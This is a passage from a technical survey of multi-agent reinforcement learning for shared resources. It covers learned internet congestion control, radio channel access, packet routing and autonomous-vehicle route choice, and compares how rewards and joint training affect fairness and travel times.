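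The pair values in a coordination graph avoid the problem in another way. A report that a road is fast gives every recipient the same advice, whereas a pair value shows what is best for one flight if another waits, so the two flights get different advice. Flights A, B and C all use the same numbers, yet B waits while the others leave. This method requires somebody to know who affects whom. Airlines' plans provide that information before departure, but drivers who pick their next road at each junction file no such plan.

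dos Santos and Bazzan suggest using the devices at the junctions to send deliberately biased travel times, in order to move drivers from the user equilibrium towards the system optimum. A device of this kind would do for a street grid what the recommender did for Q-learners on the Braess network, and would raise the same objection about misleading drivers.

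## Data flows that compete for one link

Unlike a driver who learns about other drivers' trips from a roadside device, a computer that sends data over the internet gets no direct information about other senders. As Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, the receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives, so a sender can measure its own delay and the share of its packets that went missing. It does not know the link's capacity, how many other flows share the link, or how fast they send. It usually cannot choose the route, so it controls only its sending rate. Choosing this rate is called *congestion control*. If the flows together send too fast, the link delays or drops everyone's packets.

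### How TCP divides a link

TCP, the most common protocol for sharing internet links, limits how many packets a sender may have in transit (the congestion window). Under the classic rule, the sender adds one packet to the window every round trip (the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement) and halves the window when it detects a loss. Suppose two flows with equal round trips send at 80 and 20 megabits per second (Mbps) when a 100 Mbps link overflows and both lose packets. Halving both rates reduces the gap between them from 60 to 30 Mbps. The gap then stays the same as the rates rise, because both flows add the same amount.

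| When the link is full | Flow A | Flow B | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 80 Mbps | 20 Mbps | 0.74 |
| Second time | 65 Mbps | 35 Mbps | 0.92 |
| Third time | 57.5 Mbps | 42.5 Mbps | 0.98 |
| Fourth time | 53.75 Mbps | 46.25 Mbps | 0.99 |

The *Jain index* measures how evenly N flows with throughputs x₁ to x_N share a link:

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²))

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all flows have equal shares and 1/N when one of N flows has everything. Small differences barely affect it, and even when one of two flows has twice the throughput of the other, the index is 0.90.

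The classic rule has two weaknesses. Flows with short round trips raise their rates more often, so they get more than an equal share. The rule also treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion, although wireless links lose some packets at random. CUBIC, the default TCP variant in Linux, has both weaknesses too.

### Aurora, trained alone

Jay and colleagues wanted a sender that could tell random loss from congestion. Their program, Aurora, changes its rate once per short interval, by at most 2.5%. Its neural network sees three measurements for each recent interval: how fast the delay is changing, the ratio of the delay to the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its own reward is

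10 × throughput − 1000 × delay − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, delay in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent.

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator with a single sender, on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps. In tests that also had a single sender, it filled links of 1 to 128 Mbps almost completely, with much less delay than CUBIC. They warned that Aurora could well behave unfairly, and that a version trained against TCP might learn to cause losses on purpose so that TCP would back off.

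In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora flows on one 80 Mbps link with a 4.8-megabyte buffer, and one flow left the others with no bandwidth.

They blame the reward, and the arithmetic supports them. With 1,500-byte packets, the link carries about 6,700 packets per second, so a flow that has the link to itself earns 67,000 points. Giving half the link to another flow would reduce its reward by 33,000 points. Filling the entire buffer adds 0.48 seconds of delay, which subtracts 480 points, and losing 5% of its packets subtracts 100. The reward has no term for what the other flows lose. The penalties matter more on the slow links used in training, but even there, giving up half of 300 packets per second reduces the reward 15 times as much as a 5% loss rate does.

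The reward explains why a flow would not give way, but not why one flow won, since all the flows had the same reward. A likely reason is that Aurora changes its rate by percentages. If flows at 72 and 8 Mbps both slow down by 2%, one still has nine times the rate of the other. The ratio can shrink only if the two flows react differently, but Aurora's three measurements are much the same for both because their packets wait in the same queue. Jay and colleagues chose relative measurements so that the policy would work on links of any speed. As a result, the measurements do not show whether a flow has a tenth of the link or nine tenths.

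### Astraea, trained in company

Liao and colleagues built Astraea to make flows share a link. It uses joint training based on MADDPG and differs from Aurora in several ways.

| | Aurora | Astraea |
|---|---|---|
| Flows in each training run | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Reward | The flow's own throughput, delay and loss | One number for all flows, which also covers fairness and stability |
| What the critic sees in training | The flow's own measurements | Summaries of all flows, and the link's capacity, delay and buffer size |
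| What a deployed flow sees | Relative measurements only | Its own measurements, including its highest throughput and lowest delay so far |
| Training links | 1.2 to 6 Mbps | 40 to 160 Mbps |

Every 30 milliseconds, all flows receive the same reward:

0.1 × (share of the link in use) − 0.02 × delay − 1 × loss − 0.02 × unfairness − 0.01 × instability

Unfairness is the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs divided by their total. Instability measures how much each flow's throughput fluctuates over the last five intervals. Liao and colleagues did not use the Jain index as a training signal because it hardly changes when throughputs are nearly equal. When two flows split 100 Mbps into 60 and 40 instead of evenly, the index falls by only 0.038. Under their formula, unfairness rises from 0 to 0.1, although they report 0.19.

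If one of two flows takes the whole link, the unfairness penalty is only 0.01, the same as for leaving a tenth of the link idle. This small weight can be enough because the throughput term counts the link's total, so no flow gains by taking capacity from another. Under Aurora's reward, a fairness penalty would have to outweigh the gain from every packet a flow takes from others.

In the main test, three Astraea flows joined a 100 Mbps link 40 seconds apart and had an average Jain index of 0.991. After each arrival or departure, they took 0.408 seconds on average to come within 10% of an equal share. The paper's headline claim of "8.4 times faster" compares Astraea with Vivace, which took 3.438 seconds. In Vivace, each sender keeps trying slightly higher and lower rates and moves towards the better one. Copa, a hand-designed method that reacts to delay, was about as fast as Astraea. Astraea's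 index stayed above 0.95 on links of 20 to 200 Mbps with two to eight flows.

Deployed flows have no global information, so they must coordinate through the queue. All flows on the link experience the same queueing delay. According to Liao and colleagues, the learned policy lets a slow flow tolerate more delay than a fast one before it slows down. At a given delay, slow flows therefore speed up and fast ones slow down until their rates are equal.

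The tests on the real internet ran one flow at a time, for 60 seconds, between a home network and Amazon's data centres, so they do not show how flows share a link. Between continents, Astraea averaged 732 Mbps, against 459 for Vivace and 236 for Orca, which combines a learned controller with CUBIC. These results show that a policy trained on emulated links can fill a real one.

### Tests by other researchers

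Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, 2025) ran the published Astraea model on their own emulated links. Within the model's training range, its flows shared the link very fairly. It was also the fairest method tested when two flows had different round-trip times, a case CUBIC handles poorly. Fairness declined when both flows had round-trip times of 160 to 200 milliseconds, beyond the 140 milliseconds used in training. When four flows had round-trip times of 200 milliseconds, they quickly settled on very unequal rates, and the flow that had started first kept most of the link.

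Even within the training range, some groups of four flows did not reach equal shares. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that *fair queueing* helped in the original tests, because the published configuration files switch it on. With fair queueing, the link serves each flow in turn, which equalises their shares whatever the senders do. The researchers are not certain that this explains the difference.

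Astraea also performed poorly with changing routes. When the capacity and the base round-trip time changed at random every 10 seconds, a single flow used less than half of the capacity, while CUBIC did best. Astraea compares its delay with the lowest it has ever measured, so it treats the extra delay of a longer path as congestion.

How it behaves when sharing a link with CUBIC depends on the buffer size. The table gives buffer sizes relative to the *bandwidth-delay product*, the amount of data in transit when the link is full and the queue is empty.

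| Buffer size | One Astraea flow and one CUBIC flow | One Astraea flow and several CUBIC flows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times the product | Closest to equal shares | Astraea gets at least 10 times as much as each CUBIC flow |
| 1 times | CUBIC gets more, and nearly everything at round trips above 140 ms | Astraea shares acceptably |
| 4 times | CUBIC gets nearly everything at round trips above 60 ms | Astraea gives up more |

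CUBIC keeps speeding up until the buffer overflows. In a deep buffer this causes long delays, and Astraea has learned to slow down in response. In a shallow buffer the delay never grows large enough to trigger that response. Liao and colleagues tested only the middle row, with 30-millisecond round trips. They found that Astraea shared the link acceptably there, whereas Aurora and Google's BBR took 10 to 60 times as much bandwidth as a CUBIC flow.

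### The objective or the joint training

Liao and colleagues credit Astraea's fairness to both its shared reward and its joint training, but they did not test the two separately. Comparing Astraea with a version that keeps the shared reward but gives the critic only one flow's data would show the effect of the central critic, as comparing IPPO with MAPPO does. Comparing it with a version that keeps the full critic but rewards each flow separately would show the effect of the shared reward.

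Vivace offers some indirect evidence, since its senders never train together. Each maximises a formula of its own:

rate^0.9 − 900 × rate × (growth of the delay) − 11.25 × rate × loss

The penalties are proportional to the sender's rate, so a flow that sends ten times as much is penalized ten times as much for the same loss. Under Aurora's reward, both flows would receive the same penalty. Vivace's designers proved that senders with this formula converge to equal rates, and Mazilu and colleagues confirmed that flows with equal round-trip times share the link well. Agents that each maximize their own reward can therefore reach a fair outcome if the reward has the right shape.

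Vivace, however, is slow to reach equal shares. With round trips of 120 milliseconds, three flows had hardly reached them before the test ended. When Liao and colleagues enlarged Vivace's steps, it became faster but was unstable on a link with 12-millisecond round trips. Training in advance probably accounts for much of Astraea's speed, but it is still unclear whether that training has to be joint.

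Two other designs achieve fairness by different means. Sage learns from recordings of existing methods, most designed by hand, and shares a link well between flows with equal round-trip times, within its training range. Jury, a successor to Astraea, removes throughput from the network's inputs. Its network outputs a range of possible rate changes, and a fixed rule picks one according to how much of the link the flow appears to occupy. Jury's developers report that sharing stays fair far outside its training range. Mazilu and colleagues could not check this because the code is not public.

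### Modifying Aurora

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report, asked whether smaller changes could make Aurora share without Astraea's joint training. They tried three:

1. **Reward.** They subtracted a penalty for throughput above the flow's estimated fair share, with weights λ from 0.5 to 5.
2. **Observations.** They added two inputs, the estimated number of competing flows and the flow's share of the estimated capacity.
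3. **Loss penalty.** They raised its weight from 2,000 to as much as 16,000.

In each test, one modified flow shared a simulated link with one unmodified Aurora flow. One flow had the link to itself for the first 50 of 400 intervals.

| Change | Modified flow | Unmodified flow | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two unmodified flows) | – | – | 0.901 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2.6 Mbps | 0.9 Mbps | 0.806 |
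| Penalty, λ = 1 | 2.4 Mbps | 1.2 Mbps | 0.854 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 2.3 Mbps | 1.3 Mbps | 0.876 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 3.1 Mbps | 0.4 Mbps | 0.638 |
| Extra observations | 2.3 Mbps | 1.2 Mbps | 0.863 |
| Loss weight 4,000 | 2.5 Mbps | 1.1 Mbps | 0.820 |
| Loss weight 8,000 | 1.3 Mbps | 2.2 Mbps | 0.873 |
| Loss weight 16,000 | 1.1 Mbps | 2.4 Mbps | 0.832 |

Mbrice and Liu conclude that modest reward shaping works best, and that all three changes redistribute bandwidth without wasting any, since total throughput stayed within 1%. But no modified version beat two unmodified flows. The best versions are statistically indistinguishable from that baseline, because the index varied by about 0.1 between the 50 episodes and each setting had only one training run.

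The penalty may have been too weak. If it uses the same unit as the reward, an extra packet per second earns 10 points and loses at most 5 to the penalty, so exceeding the fair share still increased the net reward at every setting Mbrice and Liu tried. This does not explain the collapse at λ = 5. They suggest that the flow learned to take bandwidth while it was alone and then keep it, but they did not test this. They attribute the decline at a loss weight of 16,000 to the same effect, although their own figures show that this flow instead gave up too much bandwidth.

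The baseline conflicts with the earlier finding that one Aurora flow starves the rest. Mbrice and Liu attribute the difference to random losses of up to 5% in their training, which made the flows cautious. This cannot be the whole reason, because Jay and colleagues had trained the original Aurora on the same range of losses. The link's bandwidth is a likelier reason. Mbrice and Liu's link carried about 3.5 Mbps, which is inside Aurora's training range, whereas the earlier 80 Mbps link was far outside it.

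Unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput as a CUBIC flow sharing its link, and the version with a loss weight of 8,000 got 5.2 times as much. The other two changes widened the gap, to 13.0 times with the reward penalty and 11.4 times with the extra observations. The reported harm to CUBIC implies that it would have reached only about 0.4 to 0.5 Mbps alone, so it was already weak in this simulator. In a single run in which flows came and went, the version with extra observations was slightly fairer than the baseline whenever three or four flows were active. This fits the idea that Aurora flows stay unequal partly because they cannot observe the size of their share.

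### Radio channels

If two devices transmit in the same time slot on a radio channel, their signals collide and neither gets through. In the simplest protocol, *slotted ALOHA*, each of n devices transmits in each slot with probability 1/n. With three devices, a packet gets through in 44% of slots. As the number of devices grows, this share falls toward 1/e, or about 37%.

*Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Naparstek and Cohen, 2017) studies users who choose a channel or stay silent in each time slot, and who learn only whether their own packets arrived. It proves that when users outnumber channels and each maximizes only its own reward, they can end up in a very inefficient equilibrium where everyone transmits all the time. A user on a crowded channel gains nothing by staying silent, so nobody has a reason to stop.

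Their remedy was to train one network centrally for all users. Because the users share a policy, any change that makes one user more aggressive makes them all more aggressive, and the resulting collisions lower everyone's reward. After training, each user runs its own copy of the network without communicating with the others. The training is the same for every reward function, so their experiments isolate the effect of the reward function.

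| Reward | What the users typically learned |
|---|---|
| Own successful packets | Few collisions, unequal shares, nobody silent throughout |
| Total successful packets of all users | Few collisions, some users transmit all the time and others never |
| Sum of the logarithms of all users' packet counts | Few collisions, nearly equal shares |

With 3 to 11 users per channel, throughput reached almost 80% under all three rewards, about twice that of ALOHA. Users can exceed ALOHA's limit because the neural network stores information about past slots, which lets them take turns. A shared reward produces fairness only if its formula favors an even split. Total throughput does not, because it counts every packet equally and stays the same when half the users are silenced, provided the others use their slots. The logarithmic reward does, because a user's first packets add much more to it than later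 ones. In training, Naparstek and Cohen approximated the logarithm with a reward of 1/m for a user's m-th success. Two users then receive a combined reward of about 5.2 if one sends 100 packets and the other none, and 9.0 if each sends 50.

Later studies have tried to do without central training. In *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025) give each device its own reward, which favours taking turns. A device gets a smaller reward for a successful transmission if it has recently transmitted on the same band. It also gets a small reward for a short silence and a penalty for a long one. Each device has access to a clock that counts to 16, so two devices can learn to share a band by using odd and even slots. In simulations, the Jain index was 48.1% higher on average than with a common baseline method, and up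 to 89.0% higher when several devices shared one band. The new method also changes the neural network and how it learns, so the reward accounts for only part of the improvement.

In *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* (2026), Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues use much simpler learners, which keep no record of past slots beyond running estimates. Each station gains 1 point for a success, loses 1 for a collision and gets 0 for staying silent. The stations train separately, and the results depend on the learning rule:

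- With two rules that change probabilities gradually, all stations settled on nearly the same transmission probability. Throughput was close to 1/e in larger networks, and the better of the two rules kept the Jain index above 0.93.
- With one form of Thompson sampling, which acts on random draws from its current beliefs about each action, a single station captured the channel. Throughput was close to 100%, and the other stations almost never transmitted.

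Both outcomes are equilibria of the same reward. If one station always transmits, any other station loses a point each time it tries. In the equal outcome, a station must be indifferent between transmitting and waiting, which requires a success chance of one half. With many stations, successes then fill about 35% of slots, just below the maximum of 37%. The collision penalty works like a toll. Without it, transmitting would never be worse than waiting, and the stations would end up in Naparstek and Cohen's bad equilibrium. The stations are still partly coordinated, because the researchers tuned one set of learning parameters for the whole network's throughput and fairness.

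In Wi-Fi, some designers combine shared and individual rewards. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025) notes that a total reward alone can lead to poor solutions, because each access point may still receive a satisfactory reward. It adds an individual penalty for collisions, proportional to the access point's transmission power.

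### Routers with a common reward

Routers, unlike senders, choose which link a packet takes next. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025) trained routers on a common reward, the negative of the travel time of every packet that arrives. Each router adjusts its own probabilities with a policy gradient method and needs no information about the network beyond that reward. The work dates from about 2001 but appeared online only in December 2025.

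Selfish routing on the Braess network that Tumer and Wolpert used, with six packets per step, leads to an equilibrium cost of 92 per packet. The routers instead learned the optimal split, which has a cost of 83 and leaves the extra link unused. Only two routers in this network have a real choice, so the shared reward contained little noise from other learners.

A second test shows a limit of the method. Two packets leave a router in every time step. A fast link takes 1 time step but drops the second packet if both use it, at a penalty of 21, and a slow link takes 6. Sending one packet down each link would take 7 time steps in total. The router draws each packet's link independently, so the best it can do is pick the fast link a quarter of the time, for an average total of 10.75 including penalties, and it learned to do this.

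Tao and colleagues made learning much faster by penalising all routers whenever a packet returned to a node it had already visited, even though only one router had made the mistake. On a six-node network with unlimited link capacity, the penalty left the best routes unchanged, because no shortest route contains a loop.

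## Vehicles that learn routes in simulated cities

Tao's routers learned on networks of a few nodes, where a formula gave the delay on each link. Newer studies of vehicles that learn their routes use street maps of real towns and a simulator that moves every car separately, so cars wait at junctions and queue behind one another. Much of this work comes from COeXISTENCE, a research project at Jagiellonian University in Kraków.

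### From commuters to a learning fleet

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, describe the software behind these experiments. It connects learning algorithms to SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. Every driver has a fixed origin, destination and departure time, and a short list of possible routes. An experiment has four stages:

1. **Human learning.** All drivers are simulated people. After each day's trip they update what they expect of each route, and they mostly choose the one that seems best. After 100 to 300 days their choices settle, though not necessarily at the user equilibrium.
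2. **The switch.** A set share of the drivers become AVs. They keep their origins, destinations, departure times and routes.
3. **Training.** Each day the vehicles choose routes in order of departure and keep to them until they arrive. The simulator returns the travel times, from which the AVs learn.
4. **Testing.** The AVs stop learning, and the researchers measure travel times over another 100 days.

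The AVs accelerate, brake and keep their distance exactly as human drivers do, so any change in travel times comes from the choice of routes. Real AVs might also use road space better by following one another more closely, but the experiments deliberately exclude this effect.

The reward can take six forms, from altruistic (less delay for everyone) to malicious (more delay for the other group). A "collaborative" AV is rewarded for reducing its own delay and its group's. This shared reward leaves out the human drivers' delay, so even a perfectly trained fleet may not bring the town to its system optimum.

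In small demonstrations, the best algorithm depended on the task. IQL did best when 20 of 100 drivers in part of Ingolstadt became AVs, each with its own reward. VDN did best when 40 of 100 drivers in part of Cologne became malicious AVs with a shared reward. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values.

### The benchmark and its first ranking

The URB benchmark runs the same kind of experiment at a larger scale. Akman and colleagues used two small French towns, St. Arnoult and Provins, and part of the German city of Ingolstadt, with 222, 523 and 1,035 drivers respectively. The drivers had 200 days to settle on routes, then 40% of them became AVs and trained for 6,000 days, which is more than 16 years of daily trips. AVs trained with IQL and IPPO received individual rewards, while those trained with MAPPO and QMIX received a shared one.

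The first published results are the best of three runs for each algorithm. Only QMIX in St. Arnoult beat the human drivers, averaging 3.12 minutes to their 3.15, and it did so in two of the three runs. QMIX was also the best learner in Ingolstadt, but its average of 4.55 minutes was slower than the human average of 4.21.

Reporting the best run favours algorithms whose results vary a lot. The project's code page, COeXISTENCE's *Urban Routing Benchmark*, has since replaced the best-run figures with averages over five runs, and the ranking for Ingolstadt has reversed.

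| Average AV trip in Ingolstadt | Best of three runs | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 4.55 min | 4.87 min |
| IPPO | 4.72 min | 4.71 min |
| IQL | 4.80 min | 4.81 min |
| MAPPO | 4.81 min | 4.82 min |
| Random choice | 4.81 min | 4.81 min |

QMIX fell from first place to last, behind random choice. The other algorithms' results hardly changed, so the change in reporting probably explains most of the drop, though the team may also have altered settings between the two versions.

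The newer results for all three towns include two simple rules. Under the *shortest-route* rule, which traffic engineers call all-or-nothing assignment, every AV takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The *greedy* rule assigns the AVs' routes centrally, without training neural networks.

| Average AV trip (minutes) | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers before the switch | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
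| Greedy rule | 3.01 | 2.74 | 4.24 |
| Shortest-route rule | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| IPPO | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.71 |
| IQL | 3.53 | 3.01 | 4.81 |
| MAPPO | 3.51 | 3.05 | 4.82 |
| QMIX | 3.21 | 3.14 | 4.87 |
| Random choice | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

Both rules beat every learner in every town. The shortest-route rule was 3% slower than the greedy one in Ingolstadt, presumably because it sends too many AVs down the same streets, but it was still much faster than the learners. In slides on *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues conclude that independent learning does not scale and performs worse than humans. That is true, but joint training scaled no better. IPPO was the best learner in Provins and Ingolstadt, and it beat MAPPO in all three towns.

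### Which humans the fleet has to beat

The benchmark counts a run as a win if the AVs are faster than the average of all human drivers before 40% of them became AVs. QMIX won four of its five runs in St. Arnoult by this measure, but the measure is flawed because the drivers who became AVs may have had shorter or longer trips than the rest.

In St. Arnoult, the drivers who became AVs very probably had shorter trips than those who stayed human. After the switch, the remaining human drivers averaged 3.24 or 3.25 minutes in every experiment, whether the AVs followed the shortest-route rule, followed a trained policy or chose routes at random. If the AVs' behaviour made no difference to these drivers, the most likely reason they were slower than the earlier average of 3.15 minutes for all drivers is that their trips had always been longer. The drivers who became AVs must then have averaged about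 3.00 minutes as humans, because 0.6 × 3.25 + 0.4 × 3.00 = 3.15.

By that standard, QMIX's best result, 3.12 minutes, is worse than that of the drivers it replaced. The two simple rules, at 3.01 minutes, roughly matched those drivers. The same calculation for Provins gives the replaced drivers about 2.73 minutes, again almost exactly the result of the greedy rule.

It also weakens the claim in Akman and colleagues' slides that the human drivers end up worse off. In Ingolstadt, the largest of the three, the remaining humans averaged between 4.20 and 4.24 minutes across all the experiments, compared with 4.21 for everyone before the switch. Their average trip was only about a second longer when the fleet chose routes at random than when it chose them sensibly.

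If 414 vehicles can choose their routes at random without noticeably slowing the other 621, these streets are not very congested, at least on those routes. Each AV then mostly needs to find a fast route for itself, and cooperation can improve little. The published table contains no estimate of the system optimum, so it is unclear how much a perfectly coordinated fleet could have gained. Tolls brought little improvement in the three real places that Ramos and colleagues modelled.

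### Why a shared reward hurts a large fleet

MAPPO differs from IPPO in both reward and training, but a calculation suggests that the shared reward alone could have slowed its learning. Suppose that the better of two routes saves a vehicle 0.6 minutes, and that each vehicle's travel time varies by about a minute from day to day while the fleet explores. By the criterion used for Pigou's roads, a vehicle needs about 44 trips to tell the routes apart if it learns from its own travel time, and about 44 times the number of vehicles in the fleet if it learns from the fleet's total.

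| | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVs | 89 | 209 | 414 |
| Trips needed with an own reward | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Trips needed with the fleet's reward | 4,000 | 9,300 | 18,400 |
| Days of training | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The travel times are only illustrative, but the noise grows with fleet size whatever their values. This fits MAPPO's results, which were slightly better than random choice in St. Arnoult and no better than random in the two larger fleets. A critic could filter out some of this noise if it learned to predict the fleet's result from every vehicle's data. In Ingolstadt, however, it would have to learn this from the data of 414 vehicles, with only one result per day.

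IPPO and IQL also did badly in Ingolstadt, but noise does not explain their results, because they used individual rewards and, by the same calculation, had more than enough trips to learn from. IQL's failure is especially odd, because simply averaging the travel times for each route should have revealed the faster one within a few months. The more likely causes are the neural networks, their settings or the non-stationarity created by hundreds of vehicles exploring at once.

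QMIX's problem is instead that its results were either good or terrible. Their standard deviation was 0.21 minutes in St. Arnoult and 0.33 in Ingolstadt, whereas IPPO's was at most 0.04 in any town. In St. Arnoult, the average and spread are consistent with four runs near 3.1 minutes and one near 3.6, which is about as slow as random choice. Like the Q-learners that cycled on the Braess network, QMIX vehicles can switch routes after a tiny change in their estimates, and training adjusts all the vehicles' estimates together. When several routes look almost equally good, one update can therefore redirect a large part of the fleet, so the outcome depends on which routes the vehicles happen to favor when training stops.

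Provins is the exception. All five runs there ended with the same average, 3.14 minutes, which is worse than random choice, so QMIX apparently settled on the same bad policy every time.

### Independent learners that did beat the humans

Independent learning does much better in the newest result on these networks. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) trained each AV separately with REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient methods. They mainly study a reward that includes marginal cost, but they also report results for AVs rewarded only for their own travel time. They trained for 10,000 days in Ingolstadt, again with 40% AVs.

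These AVs were 3.74% faster than the same drivers were before the switch, while the remaining humans became 1.66% slower. The overall average improved by 0.50%. This comparison is fairer than the benchmark's because it compares the AVs with the drivers they replaced. The AVs also became faster and the humans slower in Provins.

IPPO's vehicles in the benchmark were 12% slower than the human average on the same map with the same number of vehicles. The two studies differ in several ways:

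- The new AVs used a different algorithm and trained for 10,000 days instead of 6,000.
- The humans had 300 days to settle instead of 200.
- Each new AV saw an estimate of the travel time on each of its routes, based on vehicles that had left earlier with the same origin and destination.

Better information cannot be the main explanation in Provins. Its 523 vehicles have 517 different combinations of origin and destination, so only six of them ever follow an earlier vehicle on the same trip. The others have nothing useful to observe and must learn from their own past trips which of four routes is usually fastest. In Ingolstadt, 1,035 vehicles share 306 combinations, so 729 of them follow an earlier vehicle on the same trip.

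Part of the gain may also come from the way the humans are modelled. Their choices include a random component, which represents differences in taste and mistakes about travel times, and they stop learning after the switch. An AV that always took the fastest of its four routes would beat such a driver without any coordination. The study does not test a shortest-route or greedy rule, so it does not show how much of the 3.74% gain required learning. It also does not include a jointly trained fleet. It does show that independent learners can succeed at this scale, so the benchmark's poor results for IQL and IPPO do not mean that independent learning fails in general.

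### How long the learning takes

In the position paper *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) argue that autonomous vehicles (AVs) cannot do all their training in a simulator, because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. The length of training therefore matters, and they argue that standard algorithms need very long training or never reach a good solution. In their view, training on real streets would disrupt traffic and raise emissions, and human drivers would react unpredictably, which would make the problem harder for the AVs. The paper's later title calls for collaboration between cities and machine learning researchers.

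In the paper's simplest experiment, 22 drivers choose between two routes, and 10 of the drivers become AVs. Only IPPO and MAPPO converged, and they needed thousands of days. One caption equates 8,000 training episodes with "over 20 days", but each episode is one day's commute, so 8,000 episodes would take about 22 years, or more than 30 counting only working days.

The algorithms are inefficient even on a problem this small. Ten vehicles with two routes each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint choices. If the human drivers kept to their habits, the fleet could try all of them in less than three years, at one per day, and then keep the best.

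The benchmark adds some evidence that the training period, with its shifting traffic, harms human drivers more than the learned behaviour does. One of its measures adds up how much longer trips take during training than they did before the switch. For the remaining human drivers in Ingolstadt, this total was 1.90 with IPPO, 1.93 with IQL and 2.16 with MAPPO, against 0.49 when the AVs chose routes at random. Once training was over, the same drivers were about as fast as before the switch.

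There is a strong case for caution about a fleet that learns from scratch on real streets, but an operator could avoid this by starting with a navigation rule like the greedy one, which already does about as well as people, and letting the vehicles try alternatives rarely. The concern about human behaviour is harder to answer. The simulated drivers in the newest study never change their habits after the switch, but real commuters who found their usual road full of AVs presumably would. A policy trained against fixed habits might lose its advantage within weeks.

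### Learned driving on a real motorway

Learned control has been tested on real roads, but for adjusting speed rather than choosing routes. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities and industry partners, sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves and save fuel. Some of the control software was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Cameras along the motorway recorded how the traffic moved.

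The cars adjusted their speed but did not choose routes, so the test had no equivalent of a fleet crowding onto one road. Smoothing a wave is also an easier problem for separate learners than route choice, because it helps the drivers behind regardless of what the other equipped cars do. The test did not compare independent with joint learning, but it showed that a policy trained in a simulator can run on real cars among human drivers. The route-choice studies have not yet shown this.

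## When only some of the users learn or cooperate

A car that smooths out a stop-and-go wave helps the drivers behind it. Vehicles that cooperate in choosing routes may shorten, lengthen or not affect other drivers' trips, depending on the network, how many vehicles cooperate and whose delays they try to reduce.

### Cooperators among selfish drivers

Suppose some of the 1,000 drivers on Pigou's two roads choose the road that keeps the total travel time lowest, while the rest consider only their own trips. The selfish drivers all take the narrow road, which is never slower. Up to 500 of the cooperators take the wide one.

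| Cooperators | Cooperator's trip | Selfish driver's trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 minute | 1,000 minutes |
| 100 | 1 minute | 0.9 minutes | 910 minutes |
| 300 | 1 minute | 0.7 minutes | 790 minutes |
| 500 | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | 750 minutes |

The whole saving goes to drivers who do not cooperate. Cooperators lose nothing compared with the equilibrium, but each could do better by leaving the group, and the gain from leaving grows with the group's size. With 300 cooperators, one who leaves cuts a 1-minute trip to 0.701 minutes.

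Cooperative autonomous vehicles (AVs) can raise total travel time on some networks. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, study AVs that take the route adding least to everybody's travel time, as if they paid a marginal-cost toll that human drivers do not pay. They prove that such AVs never raise the total if all routes pass through the same points in the same order and differ only in which parallel roads they use. The AVs make no difference if every route takes the same time when empty, because AVs and human drivers then rank the routes alike.

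For the harmful case, Yi and Wei add a direct road to a Braess-type network. The road is slow, but traffic hardly affects it. Without altruistic AVs, every trip takes 13.89 and nobody uses the direct road, which takes 18.3. A trip on the best other route takes 13.89 and delays others by 4.89, a sum of 18.78, so an altruistic AV picks the direct road. The remaining drivers then change routes, and more of them use the shortcut. After they adjust, the AV's departure has saved them only 4.38 in total, while its own trip is 4.41 longer. Total travel time therefore rises until about 5% of the vehicles are altruistic AVs. The increase is less than 0.1%, but it shows that altruistic routing can increase total travel time when selfish drivers respond to it.

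### Fleets that count only their own delays

A fleet with a shared reward can shorten its own trips while slowing other drivers down. Suppose that, out of habit, 700 drivers take Pigou's narrow road and 300 the wide one, for a total travel time of 790 minutes. An operator takes over 100 of the cars, 70 from the narrow road and 30 from the wide one, and wants to minimize their total travel time. It sends all 100 down the narrow road, and their average trip falls from 0.79 to 0.73 minutes. Each of the 630 human drivers on that road now takes 0.03 minutes longer. In total, the fleet saves 6 minutes and the human drivers lose about 19.

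A fleet of 600 cars would behave differently, because its cars would mostly delay one another. It would send 360 cars down the narrow road and 240 down the wide one, leaving 640 cars on the narrow road in all. The fleet's average trip would fall slightly, to 0.784 minutes, and the human drivers' average would fall much further, from 0.79 to 0.748. On these roads, the fleet harms the human drivers if it has fewer than about 430 cars.

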